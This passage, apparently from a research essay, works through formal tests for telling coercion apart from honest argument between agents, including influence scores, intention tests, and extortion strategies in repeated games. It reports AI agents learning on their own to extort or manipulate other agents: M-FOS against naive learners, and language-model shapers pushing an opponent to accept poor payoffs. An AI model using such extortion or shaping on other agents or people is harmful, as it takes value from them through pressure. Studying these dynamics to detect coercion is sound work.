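c = D_KL[ p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ_a′ p(b | a′, s) p(a′ | s) ].

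Here b is B's action, a is what A did, a′ ranges over everything A might have done, and s is what B observes. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(b) log₂[p(b)/q(b)] over B's possible actions, in bits. If A influences several agents, the total is the sum of their scores.

Suppose A either threatens to obstruct or says nothing, each half the time. B yields after the threat and keeps the slot otherwise. After a threat, B's probability of yielding is 1, compared with an average of ½, so

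c = 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit.

Now suppose A either shows B the true figures for the afternoon or says nothing, again half the time each. B yields after seeing the figures, because 7 is more than 6, and keeps the slot otherwise. The probabilities are the same, so the truthful argument also scores 1 bit. If B responded as expected only 90% of the time, both scores would be

0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

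The scores match because the formula contains only the probabilities of actions, not what B gains or loses, what B believes or why A acted. The offer of 3.5 also scores 1 bit. The forklift would too, if A used it on half of all mornings at random and B could see this before choosing.

The score also depends on how often A threatens B. If A threatened B nine times out of ten, B would yield 90% of the time on average, and each threat would score only log₂(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. If A always threatened B, every threat would score 0, because B's behaviour after a threat would be the same as its average behaviour. An evaluator who relied on A's record would therefore miss the most persistent threats. It would be better to decide in advance how often A stays silent in the test.

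Jaques and colleagues used the measure as a reward and did not design it to detect coercion. They added it to what agents earned in two apple-gathering games and found that groups containing agents with this added reward earned more. In one case, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent that could not see that far could infer from the movement that an apple was there.

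They accept that one agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way. But they argue that this problem does not arise when agents influence each other only through messages. The listener can ignore messages and learns only from its own rewards in the game, so it should respond only to messages that help it earn more. They therefore hypothesise that influential messages must give the listener useful information.

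A credible threat meets this condition. If A has bound itself to obstruct unless B yields, B gets 1 if it keeps the slot without knowing of the threat and 3 if it hears the threat and yields, so the message makes B better off by 2. But if A had never adopted this policy, B would have kept the slot and got 6, so the policy as a whole leaves B worse off by 3. The true figures make B better off by 1 on both comparisons, since B gets 7 with them and 6 without them.

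The argument works better against bluffs than against credible threats. If A never obstructed, an agent that learned from experience would eventually find that it earned more by ignoring A's threats. When the threats are credible, the evaluator has to compare B's payoff with and without A's policy, not just with and without the message.

### Did A act in order to move B?

Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad, because a learning system may do something manipulative once, by chance, while trying out different actions. But it is hard to say what a program intends. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

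In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob could get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen.

The formal version uses a causal model, which shows how the agent's decision affects other events and its own payoff. The agent's expected payoff from what it did must be no greater than its expected payoff from some alternative, with the intended outcomes held as they actually turned out:

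E[payoff from what A did] ≤ E[payoff from the alternative, with the outcomes guaranteed].

The set of outcomes must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision can affect.

A gets 6 by threatening B. Silence would get A only 2, but if B were guaranteed to yield anyway, silence would also get A 6. A therefore threatened B to get B to yield. The same calculation applies when A shows B the true figures. A shows them to get the slot, and would gain nothing by doing so if B were going to yield anyway.

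The test does separate both from the forklift case. A gets 2 by using the forklift and would get nothing by leaving it alone, even if B were guaranteed to move anyway, so A did not use it in order to move B.

Suppose A does want B's slot. A gets 2 if it does nothing. Hiring the forklift costs 1 but adds 2 from faster unloading and 4 from getting B's slot, for a total of 2 + 2 + 4 − 1 = 7. A would hire the forklift even if B were certain to stay, because it would still get 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which is more than 2. B's move is therefore a by-product under the purpose test, even though A welcomes it.

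Ward and colleagues' definition instead counts both outcomes, getting B's slot and unloading faster, as intended. A gets 7 by hiring the forklift. Without hiring it, A would get 6 if guaranteed only B's slot, 4 if guaranteed only the faster unloading, and 8 if guaranteed both. A would therefore need both guarantees to do at least as well as it does by hiring.

Ward and colleagues included sets of outcomes to deal with people who act for several reasons. Their example is a donor who wants to help others, look generous and save tax, and who would keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Using sets makes sense for the donor, but A would have hired the forklift for the faster unloading alone. The purpose test seems better for deciding whether A put pressure on B, because A did only what its own business already justified. If the hire cost 3, the two tests would agree, because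 A would then hire the forklift only to move B, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 is worse than doing nothing.

### Testing intention from behaviour

An evaluator often cannot see what an agent believes or values, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition of intention that relies only on behaviour. The evaluator guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. In one test, they told the language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

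The evaluator could test A by telling it that B has already agreed to move. If A then drops its threat, it made the threat to get B to yield.

The test can go wrong when the information also changes something else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. Similarly, A might drop its threat on hearing that B has agreed because the message reveals that someone is watching. The evaluator should try several ways of fixing B's choice, including some that A cannot recognise as a test.

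The definition is also limited to a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, but B's response then appears only as part of A's surroundings. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) connects causal models with models of games in which several agents choose strategies. It uses a definition of causation that lets us keep some other facts as they actually were when we ask what would have happened without the supposed cause.

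An influence score can miss the effect of a threat when another agent is waiting to step in. Suppose A threatens B, and B gives up a slot. If A had said nothing, a third agent, C, would have threatened B, and B would still have yielded, so A's threat gets an influence score of 0. But C in fact stayed silent. If we hold that silence fixed, B would have kept the slot without A's threat, so the threat caused B to yield.

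### Which facts separate the threat from the argument?

We can't distinguish the threat from the true figures by the influence score or by A's intention to influence B. We also need to know how A's later conduct depends on B's choice, and how A's action changes B's payoff from keeping the slot. We can identify the lie only by checking whether B's beliefs are true.

| What A does | Influence score | Does A intend B to move? | Does A's later conduct depend on B's choice? | B's payoff from keeping the slot, before and after | Are B's beliefs true? |
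|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to obstruct, and has bound itself to do so | 1 bit | Yes | Yes | 6, then 1 | Yes |
| Shows true figures | 1 bit | Yes | No | 6, then 6 | Yes |
| Gives false figures | 1 bit | Yes | No | 6, then 6 | No |
| Offers 3.5 | 1 bit | Yes | Yes | 6, then 6 | Yes |
| Warns that its trucks will have to queue | 1 bit | Yes | Yes | 1, then 1 | Yes |
| Uses the forklift for its own deliveries | 1 bit | No | No | 6, then 2.5 | Yes |
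| Hires the forklift at a loss to drive B out | 1 bit | Yes | No | 6, then 2.5 | Yes |

Only the threat has all three features: A intends B to move, A's later conduct depends on whether B moves, and A lowers what B can get by staying. The warning about the queue does not lower what B can get by staying, because the trucks would have blocked the road even if A had said nothing. Hiring the forklift at a loss does lower it, but B cannot get the forklift back by moving, so the hire is more like taking an option away by force than like a threat.

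If A is bluffing and does not intend to obstruct, B's real payoff from keeping the slot stays at 6, but B wrongly believes that it has fallen to 1. The evaluator should therefore record both what A announced and what A would have done, so that a bluff can be distinguished from other lies.

These features, along with the condition that B yields because of the threat, could form the core of a formal definition of coercion. Smith and colleagues' 2026 definition, which is stated in words rather than formally, includes the costs and B's wish to avoid them but does not specify the baseline for measuring those costs. The choice of baseline hardly affects the verdict on the threat to obstruct, but it determines whether the threat to stop sharing forecasts counts as coercion. An evaluator who wants a formal test must still choose a baseline first.

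## When does punishment support cooperation, and when is it extortion?

Firms that share a dock deal with each other every day, so each can punish tomorrow what the other does today. Leave the morning slot aside for now, and suppose that both firms' trucks use one narrow approach road. Each day, each agent either keeps its waiting trucks off the road or lets them block it. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

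| | B clears the road | B blocks the road |
|---|---|---|
| A clears the road | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| A blocks the road | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more that day by blocking, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for B. If they meet only once, both will block and get 1 each, although both would prefer to get 3. Game theorists call clearing the road "cooperating" and blocking it "defecting", whatever the agent's reasons. The working definition used here does not count clearing the road only out of fear as cooperation.

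### How punishment keeps the road clear

Suppose A clears the road until B blocks it once, and then blocks it every day from then on. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger, and it works if B cares enough about the future. Let δ be what a payoff of 1 tomorrow is worth to B today. It is below 1 if B is impatient or if the firms might stop sharing the dock. By always clearing, B gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

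If B blocks today, it gets 5 now and 1 on every later day, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). B therefore does at least as well by clearing when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

A needs no deposit to make this threat credible. Once each agent expects the other to block, each does better by blocking too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. But both would gain by starting afresh, so B might block once and then try to persuade A to start afresh.

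Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than grim trigger. It clears the road on the first day and then copies whatever the other agent did the day before. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, it won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for comparing strategies in this game. Suppose A plays tit-for-tat, and B blocks once and then goes back to clearing. B gains 2 on the first day, when it gets 5 rather than 3, and loses 3 on the second, when it gets 0 rather than 3. B gains nothing overall by blocking if 3δ ≥ 2, which means δ is at least 2/3. If δ is 0.6, B will clear the road when A plays grim trigger but not when A plays tit-for-tat, because the shorter punishment deters less.

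Neither strategy works if the agents know which day will be their last. They can't punish each other after that day, so both will block on it. Since they will block on the last day regardless, the threat of it can't deter them from blocking on the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, cooperation becomes feasible when the players can't predict how many times they will play.

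Punishment also supports cooperation only if its target responds to it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people with simulated language-model agents in a game where each player gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. When players could pay to punish each other, people's final contributions rose by about twelve tokens, while the simulated agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

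When punishment works, it can support very unequal arrangements. Suppose A announces that it will clear the road only every other day, that B must clear it every day, and that A will block it permanently if B ever fails to. A averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 a day and B averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If B disobeys, it gets at most one good day and then 1 a day, so it complies if δ is at least about 0.85.

Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, called folk theorems. If the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs they could jointly produce can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. On the approach road, the minmax payoff is 1. Equilibria can therefore give the agents (3, 3), (4, 1.5), or a split that leaves B with barely more than 1, and A can enforce each of them by threatening to block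 the road for good. We therefore can't tell what kind of arrangement a punishment protects just from knowing that it is stable and effective.

### Extortion by formula

A can also demand an unequal share without announcing anything. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that an agent that remembers only the previous round can enforce

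s_A − 1 = k(s_B − 1),

where s_A and s_B are the two agents' long-run average payoffs. The number k, which they call the extortion factor, says how many times larger A's gain over mutual blocking will be than B's. If k is 3, A gains three times as much as B, whatever B does.

A short proof in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012), taken from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), explains how this is possible. A's probability of clearing the road may change from day to day, but over a long period the changes must average zero, because a probability can't go above 1 or below 0. Let p be the probability that A clears the road today. The change is p − 1 if A cleared the road yesterday and p if A blocked it. A chooses p separately for each of yesterday's four possible outcomes, so it can make the changes proportional to any quantity it wants to average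 zero, as long as every p is between 0 and 1.

For k = 3, that quantity is (a − 1) − 3(b − 1), where a and b are the two agents' payoffs for a single day. If it averages zero, then s_A − 1 = 3(s_B − 1). Dividing it by 26 keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1:

| What happened yesterday | Payoffs (a, b) | (a − 1) − 3(b − 1) | Probability that A clears today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cleared | (3, 3) | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
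| A cleared, B blocked | (0, 5) | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| A blocked, B cleared | (5, 0) | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both blocked | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

We can check this for a B that always clears the road, so that only the first and third rows apply. Let x be the share of days on which A clears. Then

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11.

B gets 3 when A clears and 0 when A blocks, for an average of 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91. A gets 3 when it clears and 5 when it blocks, for an average of 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 ≈ 3.73. Compared with mutual blocking, B gains 0.91 and A gains 2.73, three times as much.

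B can do no better than this against A's strategy. Press and Dyson show that both agents' payoffs are highest when B always clears, and that B cannot improve on this by remembering more of the past or by changing its own strategy rapidly. B's only other option is to refuse, which lowers A's payoff three times as much as B's. Refusing makes sense if A might then lower k. If A's strategy is fixed, B loses payoff by refusing and gains nothing.

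A also has a reason not to set k too high. With k = 5, the best payoffs are 3.94 for A and 1.59 for B. As k grows, B's best payoff approaches 1, which it could get by blocking every day, so B has less reason to cooperate. When k = 1, both agents get equal payoffs, and one version of the strategy is tit-for-tat, the best-known example of fair dealing. A can therefore move between fair dealing and extortion by changing k.

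Whether A's strategy is a threat depends on the baseline. B gets 1.91 by complying and 1 by refusing. If the baseline is mutual blocking, where B gets 1, A is offering B a gain of 0.91. If the baseline is mutual clearing, where B gets 3, A is threatening B, and B loses 1.09 even when it complies. Press and Dyson's formula measures gains from mutual blocking, so it can't be used to decide which baseline is right. Mutual clearing would be the natural baseline if the firms had kept the road clear for months before A adopted this strategy, or if the dock's rules required them to.

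An evaluator can't rely on the formula to detect extortion either. As *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, the definition requires an exact algebraic relationship between the probabilities. If A changed one probability slightly, its strategy could fail to meet the definition, yet B would hardly notice the difference.

### Generous strategies

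Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that link the two payoffs in a similar way but measure them from mutual clearing. A generous A can enforce

3 − s_A = k(3 − s_B).

If k is 3 and anything goes wrong on the road, A falls three times as far below 3 as B does. One way to achieve this is to clear the road with probability 1 after both cleared, 2/11 after only A cleared, 1 after only B cleared, and 4/11 after both blocked. Here are the average payoffs for both kinds of strategy:

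| A's strategy, with k = 3 | B always clears | B always blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | (3.73, 1.91) | (1, 1) |
| Generous | (3, 3) | (0.69, 2.23) |

The generous strategy still punishes B, which loses 0.77 if it always blocks. The extortionate strategy gives B a similar incentive to clear the road, 0.91. The two strategies differ much more in what B gets when it does.

Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations in which individuals tend to copy strategies that earn more. Generous strategies replaced extortionate ones unless the population was very small. A strategy's success in a population depends partly on how it does against copies of itself, and two extorters do badly together. If each must gain three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, so both get 1, while two generous players get 3 each. A designer whose agents will often meet each other therefore has a reason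 to make them generous, but this result does not protect a single B dealing with a single extorter.

### People against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested both kinds of strategy on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The strong programs had k = 3, and the mild ones had k = 1.5. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing, a tenth of those in the approach road example. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or whether they were playing against a person.

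| Program | Students | Program's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students who played against them, as the theory predicts. But they earned less than the generous programs, because the students would not cooperate fully with them. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generous programs. If every student had always cooperated, the strong extortion program would have averaged about €0.37 a round.

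Resisting extortion cost the students money. Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. Including €10 for taking part, students earned an average of €17.65 against strong extortion and €26.78 against strong generosity.

Hilbe and colleagues think that a concern for fairness may explain much of this, and more than half the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The students may instead have had too little time to learn which choices earned the most. The researchers reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. That reply is not decisive, because the students were far more likely to cooperate if the other player had just done so (81.1% against 22.0%). This habit works well against a generous program, which begins by cooperating and keeps cooperating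 if the student does. An extortionate program begins by defecting and never cooperates after both have defected, so a student who copied its last move would soon be stuck in mutual defection, whether or not they cared about fairness.

Later experiments found conditions under which extortion pays. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result from Hilbe and colleagues, and suggests that the students in Hilbe's experiment may not have had enough chance to learn. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners. Those who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents on average, and their partners earned 16.1. When the more powerful player did not extort, both earned an average of 22.1 cents.

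Rewards from outside the game can have a similar effect. The extorters in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* earned less than generous players until the researchers added a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected in response, which lowered their own earnings, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

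So B's willingness to resist matters a great deal, and an agent may lack it. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran the same four kinds of program against small language models. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate, which left them open to exploitation.

### Which punishments are extortion?

Agents use punishment both to enforce cooperation and to extort, and several tests look promising for telling the two apart. The table applies four of them to the approach road and to the threat to obstruct B's deliveries unless B gives up the morning slot.

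| What A does | Does A punish only harmful acts? | Does the same rule bind both agents? | Is the split equal? | Does punishment end when B complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes | Yes (3, 3) | Yes |
| Plays grim trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes (3, 3) | No |
| Clears only every other day, and makes B clear every day | Yes | No | No (4, 1.5) | No |
| Extorts B with k = 3 | No | No | No (3.73, 1.91) | Only sometimes |
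| Threatens to obstruct B unless it gives up the slot | Only if keeping the slot wrongs A | No | No (6, 3) | Yes |

**Harm.** After a day when both agents cleared the road, the extorter blocks it 2 times in 13. B has done nothing to provoke this, and an evaluator could spot it in the dock's records without calculating k. But punishing only harmful acts does not guarantee fair treatment. In the alternate-day arrangement, A punishes B only for blocking the road, which does harm A, but B can complain that A allows itself to do the same every other day. The test also depends on who is entitled to what. If B keeps the slot, A gets 2 instead of 6, but this wrongs A only if A had some claim to the slot.

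**Equal rules.** An agent can check its own strategy by asking what would happen if the other agent adopted it too. Tit-for-tat passes because two agents that play it get 3 each, while extortion fails because two extorters get 1 each. Someone could still word a one-sided rule so that it passes the test. For example, "Any firm must give up a morning slot that another firm values more" applies to both firms, but only B has a morning slot to lose. Enforcement can also be unequal but legitimate, as when the dock's owner fines firms that have no power to fine the owner.

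**Fair shares.** k gives a simple measure of how unequal a split is, but that isn't enough to tell whether the punishment enforcing it is extortionate. A threat can produce an equal split. In Nash's bargaining model, A and B got 4.5 each when A threatened to obstruct, while an honest sale gave A 2.5 and B 6.5. An unequal split can also be fair, for example if A had paid to widen the road and B had agreed to let A's trucks wait there some mornings.

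*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay about rival states developing advanced AI, suggests asking instead whether the pressure is meant to win concessions or to move a rival towards an arrangement that benefits both. Tit-for-tat fits the second purpose if it gets a B that has always blocked to start clearing, since B's payoff rises from 1 to 3. But extortion would also raise B's payoff, from 1 to 1.91, so we still have to ask who gets most of the benefit and why.

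Checking whether punishment ends on compliance does little to identify extortion, since even A's threat to obstruct would end as soon as B gave up the slot. The check does help identify needlessly severe punishment. Under grim trigger, for example, cooperation ends for good if one of B's trucks accidentally breaks down. Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to accidents, because two agents that play it can keep punishing each other in turn after a single mistake. Agents that sometimes make mistakes need a milder rule, such as generous tit-for-tat.

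### Would both sides have agreed?

Another test is whether B would have agreed to the rule that A enforces. This test explains why grim trigger, though harsh, is not extortion. Two patient agents that never made mistakes could both accept it, because each would get 3 instead of 1.

However, whether B would agree depends on the alternative. B would accept extortion with k = 3 if it could otherwise get only 1, but not if it could have tit-for-tat. We can reduce this problem by asking what the agents would choose before knowing which would be the extorter. Each would then expect an average of (3.73 + 1.91)/2 = 2.82 from extortion and 3 from tit-for-tat, so both would choose tit-for-tat.

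But this version of the test permits too much in the dispute over the slot. Before knowing who would hold it, each agent would expect an average of (2 + 6)/2 = 4 if the holder could keep it, and (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 if the holder had to give it without payment to a firm that valued it more. They might therefore choose the second rule. But B never agreed to this rule, and an agreement it would have made under other conditions is weaker evidence than an actual one, so it doesn't follow that A may now obstruct B for refusing to hand over the slot.

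In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), Garrett Hardin worried that people who share a resource, such as a pasture, will ruin it because each gains by using more. He recommended coercion that most of the people affected had actually agreed to, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Taxes were one of his examples. People rarely enjoy paying them, but they accept compulsory taxes because voluntary ones would favour those who refused to pay.

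The two firms could do something similar by asking the dock's owner to fine anyone who blocks the road. Suppose the fine is 2.5. If the other agent clears, an agent that blocks gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by clearing. If the other agent blocks, it gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is less than the 0 it would get by clearing. Clearing is therefore better for each agent whatever the other does, even if δ is 0. Both firms get 3, and neither pays the fine.

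Suppose B clears the road only because it fears the fine. Under the working definition, the owner is coercing B, because B complies with a threat. But A and B cooperated when they set up the fine, since each had reason to accept it without being threatened. Both can be true because the agreement and its enforcement are separate acts. Dafoe and colleagues make a similar point about legal contracts, which help people cooperate by letting each party agree to be punished if it breaks its word.

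Press and Dyson describe an arrangement that would work without an owner. An agent with one round of memory can set the other agent's average payoff anywhere from 1 to 3, but it cannot set its own. If A and B both know this, they can agree to set each other's payoffs at 3. Neither then gains by blocking, and each can punish the other for breaking the agreement.

People sometimes choose to join groups that can punish them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which participants repeatedly chose between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group without sanctions. Even participants who at first avoided sanctions increasingly switched to the group that had them, and by the final rounds 92.9% of participants were in it. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models a similar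 choice, the results varied widely. GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions 98% of the time, and o1-mini chose it 28% of the time.

A real agreement can still be a poor defence, because A may have got B to sign by threatening to obstruct. Hardin's reference to a majority raises another problem. If ten firms share the dock, six could vote to fine the other four for using it in the morning. All ten would have had a vote, but the four would have had no reason to accept the rule. We should therefore ask whether each firm could have refused without punishment, and whether the rule left it better off than no rule would have.

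The enforcer must also punish only for the purpose the firms agreed on. Suppose B blocks the road, and the owner threatens to charge B the agreed fine unless B pays a bribe. B agreed to the fine so that the road would stay clear, but the owner is using the threat of it to collect money for itself.

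## Can learning agents coerce without stating a threat?

B can learn to give in to an unstated threat. Suppose B reads no messages and knows nothing about A. Each morning it yields the slot with probability y. It raises y when yielding has brought higher rewards than keeping the slot, and lowers y when yielding has brought lower rewards. This is called reinforcement learning. A says nothing, but obstructs on a fraction x of the mornings when B keeps the slot.

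B averages 3 when it yields and 6 − 5x when it keeps the slot. As y rises, B's average payoff therefore changes at the rate

3 − (6 − 5x) = 5x − 3.

This rate of change is called the gradient. If x is above 0.6, the gradient is positive and B drifts towards yielding. In Ellsberg's theory, 0.6 is the critical risk here, at which a B that understood the threat would give in. A learning B changes direction at the same threshold without any beliefs about A.

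B is under pressure because A's conduct depends on B's. If B lost 5 because of A's trucks as often in the afternoon as in the morning, the gradient would stay at −3 and B would learn to keep the slot.

Obstruction also lowers A's payoff by 1 each time. If A learned only from its immediate payoffs, it would soon stop. It will keep going only if it considers what B learns from A's trucks. Choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns is called opponent shaping.

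### Looking one step ahead

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, known as LOLA. An ordinary learner treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed. A LOLA agent first predicts how the other agent will change, then adjusts its own behaviour to do well after that change. In terms of payoffs, the formula given in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) has A maximise

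V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇V_B).

V_A and V_B are the agents' expected payoffs, θ_A and θ_B are the numbers that set their behaviour, and ∇V_B is B's gradient. The learning rate η controls how far B moves in one step.

At the dock, θ_A is x and θ_B is y. A predicts that B will move to y′ = y + η(5x − 3). A's payoff will then be 6y′ + (1 − y′)(2 − x), which changes with x at the rate

−(1 − y′) + 5η(4 + x).

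The first term is what A loses directly by obstructing, and the second is what A gains because B learns to yield. Suppose x and y are both 0.5 and η is 0.1. An ordinary learner would use only the direct loss, a rate of −0.5, and obstruct less. The LOLA agent predicts that y′ will be 0.45 and gets a rate of −0.55 + 2.25 = 1.7, so it obstructs more.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners reliably end up defecting against each other, but two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. Each learned to reward cooperation and punish defection because doing so would teach the other to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues also ran a tournament of learning methods in this game, and LOLA earned the highest average payoff.

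LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, meaning one that ignores how others learn. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

### Looking further ahead

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS, a method that treats the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. The two agents play an episode of the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent updates its strategy, and they play again. M-FOS is rewarded for its total payoff across all the episodes, so it can gain by giving up payoff early if this makes the opponent more useful later. It needs no formula for how the opponent learns, because it can observe the results. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional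 Games* (2023) describes M-FOS as separating the task of shaping from the task of playing.

M-FOS played tit-for-tat against a naive learner until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between extortion and outright defection (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). Lu and colleagues found that its strategy came close to Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, although nobody had programmed M-FOS to use it. M-FOS also extorted LOLA agents.

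In another test, M-FOS also extorted an opponent that could see its next strategy and calculate the best response, even though the game gave both players the same options. An agent that always plays the best response to whatever strategy it faces never accepts a worse result to make the other player change strategy, so M-FOS could choose the strategy whose best response favored M-FOS.

### Shaping between language models

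Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi applied these ideas to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). They trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Each pair played five episodes of 20 rounds. One agent, the naive learner, updated after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

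| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally cut it further. The opponent ended with a payoff of 0.10 per round, though it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. A coerced agent gives in because refusing would be worse, but this one would have gained by refusing. The shaper had taught it to make a mistake, which is closer to manipulation than to coercion.

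Chicken is a better parallel to a threat. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash. Early in training, the shaper almost entirely stopped swerving, and its opponent learned to give way, which was the opponent's best choice given what the shaper was doing. The shaper may go straight whatever the opponent does, but the crash, like the obstruction at the dock, happens only if the opponent doesn't give way.

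In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled for hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag, and the payoff of the shaper's opponent roughly tripled. Shaping is therefore another skill that can be used for both coercion and cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which chose between two fixed actions and could not negotiate, so their results are weak evidence of how larger models would shape each other through conversation.

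A language-model agent can also adapt without retraining by responding to what has already happened in the same interaction, which is called in-context learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that in-context learning is enough to make an agent open to extortion. The researchers trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from what came before, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. One agent played against many randomly generated strategies and learned to work out which one it faced and adapt to it. The researchers then stopped training this agent and trained a second one against it. The second learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt.

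When Weis and colleagues paired two of these extorters and let both keep learning, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Two extorters that stick to Press and Dyson's fixed formula get only the payoff from mutual defection. Agents also learned to cooperate when half their training games were against other learners and half were against random strategies. Without the random strategies, or when told whom they were playing, the agents ended up defecting.

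The result can only loosely be called an agreement, because each agent cooperates in response to the other making the alternatives less rewarding, much as two tit-for-tat players do. Still, both do better than they would under mutual defection, and neither has extracted a larger share. The danger is greater when only one agent is shaping the other.

### A firm that reacts faster

The clearest worked example of such an encounter comes from pricing. Suppose A and B now set prices for two firms that sell similar goods. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay ask what happens if A can change its price more quickly than B and commits to a pricing rule. Large online retailers do differ in speed, with some updating prices several times an hour and others once a week.

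Both firms set a price at the start of each period. A sees B's price and can respond within the period, but B has to wait for the next one. Let α be the fraction of the period during which A's response is in force. If A updates every 15 minutes and B every hour, α is 3/4. A keeps the same pricing rule in the next period with probability γ, and values profit in the next period at β times profit now. Both β and γ lie between 0 and 1, and their product measures A's commitment. B maximises its profit in the current period.

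A picks a target price for each firm, t_A and t_B. Its rule is to charge t_A if B charges t_B. If B charges anything else, A switches to whatever price earns A the most against it. Write σ(p) for A's response when B charges p, and π_A and π_B for the firms' profits, with each firm's own price first. If B's current price is p_B, A chooses the targets that maximise

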